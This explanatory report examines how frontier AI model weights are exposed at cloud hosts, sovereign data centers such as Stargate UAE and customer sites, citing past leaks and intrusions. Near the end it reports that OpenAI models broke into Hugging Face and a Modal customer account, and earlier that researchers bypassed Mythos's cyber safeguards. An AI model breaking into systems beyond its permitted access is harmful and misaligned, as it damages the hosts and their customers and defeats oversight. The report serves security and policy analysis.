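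In June, however, Apple announced five models built in collaboration with Google. Four run on Apple's chips, two on customers' devices and two on Apple's servers. Apple's Amar Subramanya said the company had trained these four on proprietary data and refined them with the outputs of Gemini models, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). This is distillation, which requires Gemini's outputs but not its weights. Some doubt remains because Apple also says its models share a common initial foundation and does not specify what Google contributed to it. Still, there is no good public evidence that Gemini itself runs on Apple's servers.

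The fifth and strongest model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud. Apple therefore has weights in a competitor's data centers, the reverse of what the press expected. NVIDIA reports that OpenAI also runs some of ChatGPT on Google Cloud. If AFM 3 Cloud Pro contains a good deal of Gemini, Google has given up very little by sharing it, because the weights never left Google's data centers.

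Apple keeps an unusual amount of control for a cloud customer. Its paper *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple controls all the service's software and that its devices will trust only software it has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine involved. These measures are meant to protect what users type. Apple makes no comparable promise about the weights, though software that keeps Google's staff from reading users' messages should also make the model harder to copy. If Apple fell out with Google, it could end the service by stopping its devices from sending requests there, but this would not erase the files on Google's drives. Neither company has disclosed which Google regions are involved, according to InfoQ.

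Apple distributes its smaller models far more widely. The larger of its two on-device models has 20 billion parameters and sits in the flash storage of every device that uses it. Apple presumably judges that losing a model of that size would do only modest harm.

### Running a model without being able to read it

A customer who fears being cut off wants a copy of the model that works without the developer, while a developer who fears theft wants the copy to stop working without its involvement. These aims are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a customer can run a model without being able to read its weights. A ministry that has quarreled with Washington needs to use the model but doesn't need to copy the file. A developer could in principle sell it a sealed machine that nobody can open and that runs for years without any outside connection.

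The same conflict returns when a server breaks, because someone has to unlock the weights for its replacement. If the customer can do this alone, it can also unlock them for a machine rigged to copy them. If only the developer can do it, the customer can run the model independently only until the hardware fails. With Cirrascale's server, the developer seems to keep this control, since new versions and replacement machines both come through Google or its partners.

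Sellers' arrangements differ widely, most clearly in how long a model keeps running after contact with the developer ends.

| Arrangement | Who administers the machines | Running time without the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, connected | Google the software, customer the hardware | 30 minutes |
| Gemini, air-gapped | Google, a partner or both | No limit published |
| Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated (planned) | Mainly a local partner | Up to 12 months, if the platform's terms cover Gemini |
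| Nova 2 Lite in Amazon's European cloud (announced) | Amazon | None, since Amazon is also the developer |
| OpenAI for Germany (planned) | SAP's Delos Cloud | Not public |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro on Google Cloud | Google the hardware, Apple the software | Not public |
| Open-weight models | Whoever runs them | Unlimited |

Google offers or plans both a 12-month and a 30-minute limit on how long a machine can run disconnected from Google. A year would give a government time to find another supplier, but also time to try to break the encryption of a running machine without Google watching. The 30-minute limit gives Google a good chance of noticing when a machine loses contact, but it is almost no help to a customer worried about American sanctions.

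A developer can also limit the damage from theft by choosing which model to send. If the only copy on a customer's premises is a small model from last year, its theft harms the developer much less, and the customer still has a working model. Google's connected version follows this pattern, whether or not Google intended it as a precaution. The compromise is hard to sustain commercially, however. Driggers's main selling point is that customers get "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing.

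Each customer that installs a model also adds a site where the weights are held. If a hundred banks each buy a sealed server, a hundred more buildings will hold a copy of the weights, each with its own set of people who can touch the machine. This is hard to reconcile with RAND's advice to keep few copies, even if every server is well made, because a flaw in one would probably be present in all of them. Driggers expects other frontier developers to follow Google soon.

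## Stargate UAE and frontier models in Gulf data centers

In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its first large part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. The cluster would have more than a thousand racks, on a site owned by a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. The dispute is about weights that are probably not there yet, since the site had no working capacity in late November 2026 and OpenAI has not said which models it will run there.

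### The campus in December 2026

The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the UAE's president, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The original plan was a single campus of 10 square miles. From there, American cloud companies could offer fast service to nearly half the world's population, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

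G42 is building Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), a statement on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the network security. The research group Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them (*OpenAI Stargate UAE*). If so, G42 owns both the building and the hardware, while two American companies run the software.

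The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are late. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Abu Dhabi official, promised them for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National (2025). By June 2026 the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In late October G42 still expected to open in 2026 but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

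On November 23, Epoch AI listed the site as under construction with no working capacity, and projected that the first two buildings would be running in December. That projection may be unreliable because its latest satellite image of the site was a year old. By early December, there was no public sign that the buildings had opened. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028.

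In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the wider campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). If Google and Microsoft run models there, several developers' weights could end up on a site with a single landlord.

### What OpenAI would keep there

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives the cluster's size and partners but doesn't name any models. OpenAI also promises to make ChatGPT available across the UAE. That alone doesn't require weights in the country, since people in Dubai can already use a model that runs in Texas.

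Other statements suggest that the weights will be stored on site. In their launch statement, the partners promise "low latency inferencing", meaning quick answers from nearby machines. Those machines would need the weights. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said in the same statement that every Emirati government agency and commercial institution would be able to connect its data to the world's most advanced models. If that is a serious plan, OpenAI will be under pressure to keep current weights in Abu Dhabi rather than old ones.

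There would also be many copies. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 systems draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so the first phase could power about

200,000 kilowatts ÷ 140 kilowatts per rack ≈ 1,400 racks

and each rack has enough memory for several copies of a one-terabyte model. The copies would all sit at one exposure point, but technicians would have to repair and replace parts in all 1,400 racks. Whether those technicians would work for OpenAI, Oracle or G42 is not public, and neither is who would guard the building. At the middle of its security scale, RAND would not accept the building's owner as the guard.

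### US rules on weights since January 2025

The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips for years, and in January 2025 it began to control model weights as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send the weights of certain closed models abroad, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains.

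The control applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted models with published weights and any closed model weaker than the best published one. The set of controlled models would therefore shrink each time a company published a stronger open model. BIS also planned to let developers store the most advanced weights outside the United States only under strict security conditions.

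The rule also required cloud companies that helped customers from most foreign countries train models above the threshold to ask whether those customers meant to export the weights, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. BIS reasoned that weights, being digital, are likely to be moved across borders.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind the rule and that it "remains legally in effect". News reports had generally treated the announcement as the end of the rule. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical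 Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Older rules still required a license for every shipment of advanced chips to the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. Commerce attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The text of these requirements is not public, so it is unclear whether they covered model weights stored on the machines.

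In June 2026 the government restricted models much more than the Diffusion Rule had. On June 12, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models after a report that researchers could bypass the safeguards on the models' cyberattack skills. The letter required a license before any export or any access by a foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice and shut both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions. It then withdrew the controls entirely, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

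The law firm's main doubt about the letter concerned remote access, which Commerce had said for years was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A letter that covered only sending the weights file abroad might be easier to defend, because that is a more ordinary kind of export than having a model answer a foreigner's question.

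### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of favored export destinations that includes long-standing NATO allies. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the department cited the UAE's support in the war against Iran and its commitment to stop the diversion of American technology.

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, in the Federal Register, still requires a license for advanced chips by default but lists who no longer needs one.

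| Recipient in the UAE | Terms |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | License-free chips; state-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
| G42 and Core42, which is also Emirati | License-free chips until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | License-free chips and other controlled goods, with no expiry date |

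G42 and Core42 lose their approval on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts first. BIS expects them to "become U.S. companies" by that date, and if they don't, they will have to apply to stay on the list. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. American ownership would give the U.S. government more control over the company, though the data center and most of its staff would still be in Abu Dhabi.

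Anthropic is not on the list, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft are, and all three sell its models. A developer's weights could therefore end up in the country even if the developer is not on the list.

### What governs weights now

The July rule covers chips, servers and many other goods, from satellites to thermal cameras, but not model weights. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights was still in the regulations in May 2026. In July BIS confirmed that the regulations also still contained a worldwide license requirement for chips, which it was enforcing only for some destinations. This suggests that a developer formally needs a license to store closed weights in Abu Dhabi, but that the requirement is not enforced.

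A cautious company might still worry about enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out that the government has five years to bring a case for an export violation, so a later administration could in theory pursue shipments made while this one was not enforcing the rules. Companies that relied on Commerce's announcement would have a strong defense, but few would want to have to argue it in court.

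Separate rules still forbid exports for certain military and intelligence uses, even with approval under the July rule. Commerce could also send another letter like the one Anthropic received, which took effect immediately and needed no public process. Apart from these limits, the protection of weights in the Gulf depends on the developer's own policy and on private contracts.

US policy has in effect gone in opposite directions within two months. In June the government treated any foreigner's access to two models as a national security threat, but in July it cleared the way for the machines that would run such models in the Gulf, without asking how anyone would guard the models.

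### The case for concern

The main worry is the host state's power. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that infrastructure abroad operates under local law, and that governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. In most countries, the government that gives such an order is at least somewhat separate from the landlord that receives it. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser controls the landlord, so he could get into the building without a court order or a public quarrel with G42.

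His next options depend on details that are not public. OpenAI and Oracle would run the software, and if OpenAI also holds the encryption keys, a seized rack that had lost power would be of little use for obtaining the weights. A running machine would be harder to protect. The state could also pressure employees. Foreign staff need visas to work in the UAE, and a local Oracle employee is subject to Emirati law.

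American officials worry most about theft by China. Just Security cites G42's reported ties to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and warnings from US intelligence agencies about the UAE's wider relationship with Beijing. It also argues that the July rule removed limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers, because those limits were conditions of chip licenses that G42 no longer needs.

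Remote use is a weaker threat to weights than it may sound, because a Chinese company that rents G42's machines can train its own models on them but doesn't get access to OpenAI's machines on the same campus. The danger to weights would come from shared administrators, shared networks or Chinese equipment in the building. It might also come from an Emirati official who passes a copy to Beijing in return for a favor. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, but a state that has good relations with both the United States and China has more opportunities to do it than one with a single patron.

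The last complaint is that Washington has given up some of its oversight and leverage. When each shipment needed a license, the Commerce Department could demand reports and refuse the next batch. Just Security concludes that protecting weights from cyber theft may become harder because the US government now has "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver in the Gulf". It adds that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in exchange.

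That criticism of the July rule is fair, but it somewhat understates the controls that remain. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. The April 2027 deadline gives Commerce an early chance to demand something from G42. The US government also still has authority over the American companies that hold the weights and would operate the site.

Abu Dhabi also has influence over the developers. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI signed a series of agreements there covering energy, investment and public services. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A developer that depends on a state for capital, customers and data centers may hesitate to accuse that state of theft, or to withdraw its model weights because of a suspicion.

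### The case for the project

When the two governments announced the campus, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, The Straits Times reports. It also promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments said they would work together to verify customers' identities. They reserved the campus's computing power for approved cloud providers and large American cloud companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The UAE has some reason to keep these public promises because it wants more chips next year.

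Having American companies run the site is the more concrete safeguard. If OpenAI and Oracle run the machines, they can decide who logs in and watch for unusual copying, which developers mostly cannot do on closed government networks. In that narrow respect, a developer could have more control over its weights in Abu Dhabi than on a classified network at home. The July rule also lets the listed American companies bring in restricted security equipment for their data centers without a license.

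In April 2024, before the Stargate UAE campus existed, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed a binding security agreement that they had worked out with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The following month, Smith said that a later stage of the deal could involve sending model weights to the UAE, and that Microsoft had considered walling off the part of a data center that held chips and weights and restricting who could enter it. The deal shows that a developer can ask an Emirati host for more than ordinary cloud terms, but its full text is not public, and nothing suggests that it covers OpenAI's machines at Stargate UAE. It also has the usual weakness of contracts with state-linked companies, because Microsoft could not enforce it against a theft until the theft came to light.

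Supporters also argue that refusal would not keep the UAE out of advanced AI. The country has the money and electricity to run systems bought elsewhere, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has already put money into a Paris data center built around the French developer Mistral. They say that if Emirati ministries run on American models and chips, Washington can pressure the UAE by threatening to withhold the next generation, but that this threat would not work if the UAE had bought Chinese systems.

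This is a good argument for selling the UAE access to models, but it supports storing the weights there less clearly. An Emirati ministry could depend on OpenAI just as heavily if the model ran in Virginia. Storing the weights locally makes the service faster, keeps it running if a cable fails, and provides the sense of control that customers of sovereign services elsewhere also pay for. It also weakens the threat to withhold access, because a state with a working copy on its soil could be tempted to keep it.

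Power is another reason to build abroad. Brookings lists slow grid connections, shortages of equipment and labor, and local moratoriums on data centers as constraints in the United States, but also says the country connects new sites to power faster than most others. According to an estimate in Just Security, a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months to connect in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. Saving two months is a weak reason to accept another government's jurisdiction, so Emirati money and proximity to customers in the region are probably the stronger attractions.

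### Counting chips and copying weights

In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, defended chip sales to the Gulf partly by arguing that modern server racks weigh more than a ton and are too heavy to smuggle out by hand. He also argued that inspectors could check the owner's claims by visiting the data center and counting the racks.

The argument holds for some hardware. Brookings notes that standalone processors such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 are suitable for smuggling because a person can carry them, whereas the very large chips made by Cerebras are much harder to steal. The liquid-cooled racks planned for Stargate UAE are probably closer to the Cerebras chips, at least while assembled. Taking a rack also leaves a gap and deprives the owner of its use.

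A frontier model's weights fit on a laptop drive, and copying them leaves the original in place and working. An inspector who counts the same 1,400 racks on Monday and Friday can't tell from that whether someone copied the weights in between. Inspectors would need access records, which are held by whoever administers the machines.

Inspecting chips helps establish whether China is getting American hardware. It protects model weights only a little, by making it harder for a thief to get the machines needed to run a stolen model. A thief who wants to run one copy for study, or to strip out its safeguards, needs only a few racks. The July rule also weakens this protection in the UAE, because government agencies and G42 can now import suitable machines without a license. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights in Abu Dhabi would still have to find its own chips, but the host would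 not.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged structures, cut power and started fires that set off sprinklers, which caused water damage. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain.

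Iran's armed forces have also declared Stargate UAE a target. In April, they released a video with a map that purported to show the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. This makes the UAE and Bahrain entries in Amazon's region tables even weaker evidence that copies of model weights are held there.

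No one has reported that weights went missing in the strikes, but theft could be easier in the days after a strike. Guards, firefighters and repair crews come and go, cameras may be off, and staff may hurriedly move drives to another building. Encryption in storage should protect a drive taken from the rubble, but it helps less if administrators have opened emergency access to restore service.

### Spreading the campus out

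Reuters reported in September that, because of the war, the UAE would probably replace the single campus with a network of data centers across the country. The first phase would go ahead near Al Dhafra with some added protection. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside the mountains of the north and northeast. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

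Spreading computing across several sites makes sense against missiles, since one attack can no longer disable everything. But it may make weights easier to steal, though this is an inference that nobody involved has stated. The number of copies depends mostly on how much computing the UAE buys and would be large on one campus too, but dispersal adds places to protect. Ten sites need ten sets of guards, ten delivery routes and ten groups of technicians, along with network links between them, and a thief can choose the least secure site. Dispersal also conflicts with RAND's advice to keep weights in a small number of well-guarded locations.

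The export rules would not slow this down. The July rule gives no addresses for G42 or Core42, so it does not seem to tie their approval to any one site.

Dispersing data centers across separate sites could keep different companies apart, so that a thief who broke into one developer's building would not be next door to another's. A mountain bunker with one entrance and no neighbors is also easier to guard than a campus of 10 square miles. The security benefit depends largely on whether the UAE builds a few hardened sites or many ordinary ones.

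A data center in the UAE is likely to earn less than one in the United States, according to a Just Security analysis that assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs and war insurance that costs 0.5% of capital spending each year. The analysis describes these assumptions as fairly conservative. Gulf governments can afford lower returns, but American companies that can build elsewhere may invest less in the Gulf than they announced.

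### Different losses for training and inference

In an August 2026 paper, Brookings argues that the useful question is which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It names four risks (theft, foreign jurisdiction, long-term dependency and physical attack) and leaves the method for weighing them to later papers. For model weights, the answer depends heavily on whether a site trains models or only runs them.

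Inference benefits from being near users, and it exposes a model that the developer already sells. Training can happen almost anywhere, and a training site would hold an unreleased model, saved copies from many stages of the run, and the methods and data used to train it. Brookings groups research use of finished models with training as similarly sensitive, which seems right because a laboratory would use its best unreleased model for research.

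All the public descriptions of Stargate UAE emphasize inference, but the hardware would not limit it to that. Epoch AI projects that the full cluster could perform 4 × 10^21 operations per second at low precision, and the first phase has about an eighth of that capacity, or 5 × 10^20. At full speed, it would pass the Diffusion Rule's threshold in

10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^20) = 200,000 seconds

or a little over two days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of full speed, which makes it about a week. The first 200 megawatts could therefore train a model that the United States once considered too sensitive to export without a license. Whether they do is up to OpenAI, and it has made no public promise either way.

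Theft, destruction and coercion would also cost a developer different things.

| Event | If the site only runs models | If the site also trains them |
|---|---|---|
| Secret copying | A model already on sale gets out, without the developer's controls on its use | An unreleased model and the means of building its successor get out |
| Missile strike | Customers lose service until other sites take over; the weights survive elsewhere | The developer loses months of work unless it has saved copies elsewhere |
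| Pressure from the host state | The state can demand a copy or threaten the service | The state can also hold up the developer's next product |

Backups abroad solve most of the problem of missile strikes but do nothing to prevent theft. They also weaken coercion, since a developer with enough spare capacity elsewhere can refuse a demand and lose only its Gulf business. A developer with a tenth of its computing in Abu Dhabi could probably leave, but one that had moved half of it there, and had taken Emirati money to pay for it, might be unable to, even if every copy of the weights was perfectly encrypted.

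## Leaks and break-ins at customers and cloud hosts

Much of the argument about hosts concerns what they or their governments could do, and far less is publicly known to have gone wrong. Weights from Meta and Mistral leaked after the companies gave them to researchers or customers. Microsoft, as a host, lost a key that opened its customers' email, and it also used engineers in China to help maintain US defense systems. Nobody has shown that either failure exposed AI weights. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights from any host.

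### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers, approving applicants case by case and allowing only noncommercial research. On March 3, a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Torrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

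Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that the leaked files matched the official ones when he compared them. Meta would not discuss where the leak came from and said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that someone mocked that process by proposing to add the torrent links to LLaMA's GitHub page. It is not public whether Meta ever identified the leaker.

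Meta could do little except send copyright notices. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that it began sending them within days. On March 20, a firm acting for Meta asked GitHub to take down a repository for downloading LLaMA (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories, the original and its copies. By then the torrent had been circulating for 17 days, and the notice did not affect it. Chris Meserole of Brookings told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to malicious people who looked for it.

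In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, complained to Meta about the release's "seemingly minimal protections". Their letter for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked how many researchers had received the weights, and whether Meta had considered letting them use the model through an interface instead. Their criticism of the security is hard to dispute, because each approved researcher could download a complete, readable copy, and a single careless or defiant recipient could leak it. Meta may have been less concerned than the senators, since it published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download that July.

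### Mistral's early-access model, 2024

Around January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model with 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that on one benchmark the model came close to GPT-4, then widely considered the strongest model. Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that the leaked model was his company's. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 so that a few selected customers could start work quickly.

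Mensch said the leaked copy was watermarked, meaning it carried a hidden mark. He did not explain how he knew where the leak came from, but the watermark probably identified the source if Mistral had marked each customer's copy differently. Such a mark helps a developer find the leaker afterward and may discourage some people from leaking, but it does not prevent copying.

The copy was also quantized, or stored less precisely to save space. The three files listed by miqudev, in *miqu-1-70b*, are 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the full model would take

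70,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

so the smallest file is less than a fifth of that size and fits on a cheap memory stick. RAND's warning that a thief need not move the whole file was therefore more than theoretical, and the model had impressed people in its reduced form.

Mensch does not seem to have asked for the files to be removed. He suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still there about a year later. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that Mistral planned to take them down. Mistral had less reason to object because the model was old and the company had, in Mensch's words, distributed it "quite openly". A developer that lost its best model would have far more reason to object, but it would have much the same options as Meta did.

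Neither case is much evidence of how easily someone could steal a closed frontier model now. In both, people outside the company had a usable copy of the file, and nothing technical seems to have stopped them from passing it on. Cloud companies that sell Claude or GPT never send the file to customers. A bank employee who wanted to leak Gemini from one of Google's connected servers would first have to defeat its confidential virtual machines. An air-gapped site such as Los Alamos, where the customer holds the keys, is closer to the two earlier cases, although a nuclear laboratory guards its machines better than a university department does.

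Frontier models are also bigger. The largest version of LLaMA took up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, roughly a twelfth of the Kimi K3 download. But both leaks probably started with someone who had permission to use the copy, and the risk of such a leak remains wherever a customer's or host's staff can reach readable weights.

### The stolen Microsoft key

When a user logs in, a large cloud company issues them a token, a digital pass that its other services accept, so they don't have to enter a password every time they open a file. The company signs each token with a secret key, and anyone who steals the key can make valid tokens in other people's names.

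In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China used one of Microsoft's signing keys to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government.

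Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw in Microsoft's software allowed it to work on business and government accounts as well. With the key and the flaw, the group could open "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world", according to the Board. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a large outage. It had no system to warn staff that a key still in use was getting old.

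The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its security team had written, which used a detailed access log that Microsoft included only in a more expensive license. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key. Nine months later it still did not know, and it lacked the logs to find out. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realized it had no evidence for a central part, but it did not correct the explanation until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Whether the group took other keys was also unresolved.

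The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The good practices it collected from across the industry included replacing keys automatically, storing them in isolated hardware and, in some cases, limiting a key to a single customer. These findings are mildly reassuring about Amazon and Google, and they show that the choice of host matters. Microsoft announced a security reform program in November 2023, but in January 2024 it disclosed a second intrusion, by a group that the US government attributes to Russian intelligence. That group reached senior staff's email and some of the company's source code.

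The group used the stolen key to access mailboxes, which is very different from copying a model off the machines that run it. Microsoft was already hosting OpenAI's models in 2023, but nobody has reported that the group targeted them. Still, the security company Wiz concluded that the key could sign tokens for many more kinds of application than Microsoft first acknowledged.

If a stolen key works across a host's whole cloud, a thief can go after a copy of the weights in London as easily as one in Virginia, despite the guards and locked racks at each site. It then matters little how many copies the host has. Encryption in storage may not help either, because a system that accepts a forged identity may also release the decryption keys to it. The thief would still need a key with power over the right systems, which a well-run host would keep separate from customers' logins. Such separation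 can fail, however, as it did between Microsoft's consumer and business accounts.

### Engineers in China and their escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Pentagon required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft satisfied this rule with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the commands on instructions from engineers abroad.

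Many escorts could not judge what they were entering. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one told ProPublica. One contractor advertised the job from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as desirable. An employee said the contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China.

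Microsoft replied that its workers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it also reviewed requests internally and checked code automatically. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system agreed that an escort would not recognize a harmful script with an innocent name, but thought an attacker could have disrupted only a limited range of systems. ProPublica found no attack carried out this way, but noted that one would be hard to detect. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, so ProPublica's findings do not cover the secret networks where the Pentagon now runs commercial models. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft had confirmed using a similar arrangement in a cloud for other federal agencies.

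The arrangement complicates the argument between Habryka and Karnofsky about which people at a host count as insiders. Karnofsky's test was authorized access to the weights, and Habryka's was access to the machines. On paper, an engineer in China who dictates commands to an escort has neither. The escort has access but relies on the engineer's knowledge, and an access log might show only the escort's name. A developer that asks a host for a list of everyone who can reach its weights could get an accurate list that omits the engineers dictating the commands.

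Pentagon officials said they had also been unaware of the program, and the security plan that Microsoft gave them in 2025 mentioned neither its operations in China nor foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems that July. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon banned the practice in September and told vendors to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, and that a law passed in December extended the ban to people in Russia, Iran and North Korea and to indirect access. Under the same law, the DoD Office of Inspector General opened its *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* in March 2026. These rules protect the Pentagon's systems, so a developer whose weights sit in an ordinary commercial cloud region has to negotiate its own.

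Even a government can struggle to find out how a host works. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, report that federal reviewers spent years trying to learn how one of Microsoft's largest government cloud products protects data as it moves between servers. Microsoft never fully explained it, and the reviewers could not vouch for the product's security, but the government approved it anyway. A frontier developer may do better, because it has expert staff and a cloud company badly wants its business. But the developer may also, like the government, accept a product whose security it can't confirm because the product is too useful to turn down.

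### Outsiders who used Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at hacking, so they could improve their defenses before a wider release. A small group in a private online forum gained access the day Anthropic announced the program and used the model regularly afterward, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, and its source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity work.

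Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It saw no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The demonstration makes it very likely that the access was real, though Anthropic did not say so.

The group used Mythos without authorization, but nothing in the reports suggests that anyone copied the weights. Its access lasted only as long as the login worked, and Anthropic could end it by closing the account. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". That reasoning applies much more to logins than to copies of the weights. Anthropic had restricted Mythos more tightly than any of its earlier models on sale, yet the group apparently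 needed only a contractor's employee to get around the restriction at once. The same lapse would be far more serious if a contractor's account could also reach the machines that store a model.

### No confirmed theft, and how little that proves

Neither of the closest recent cases is a known theft of closed frontier weights. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation, which does not require the weights, to copy the abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In July, OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also got into a customer's account at the cloud company Modal, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That incident shows that AI systems can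 now break into hosts.

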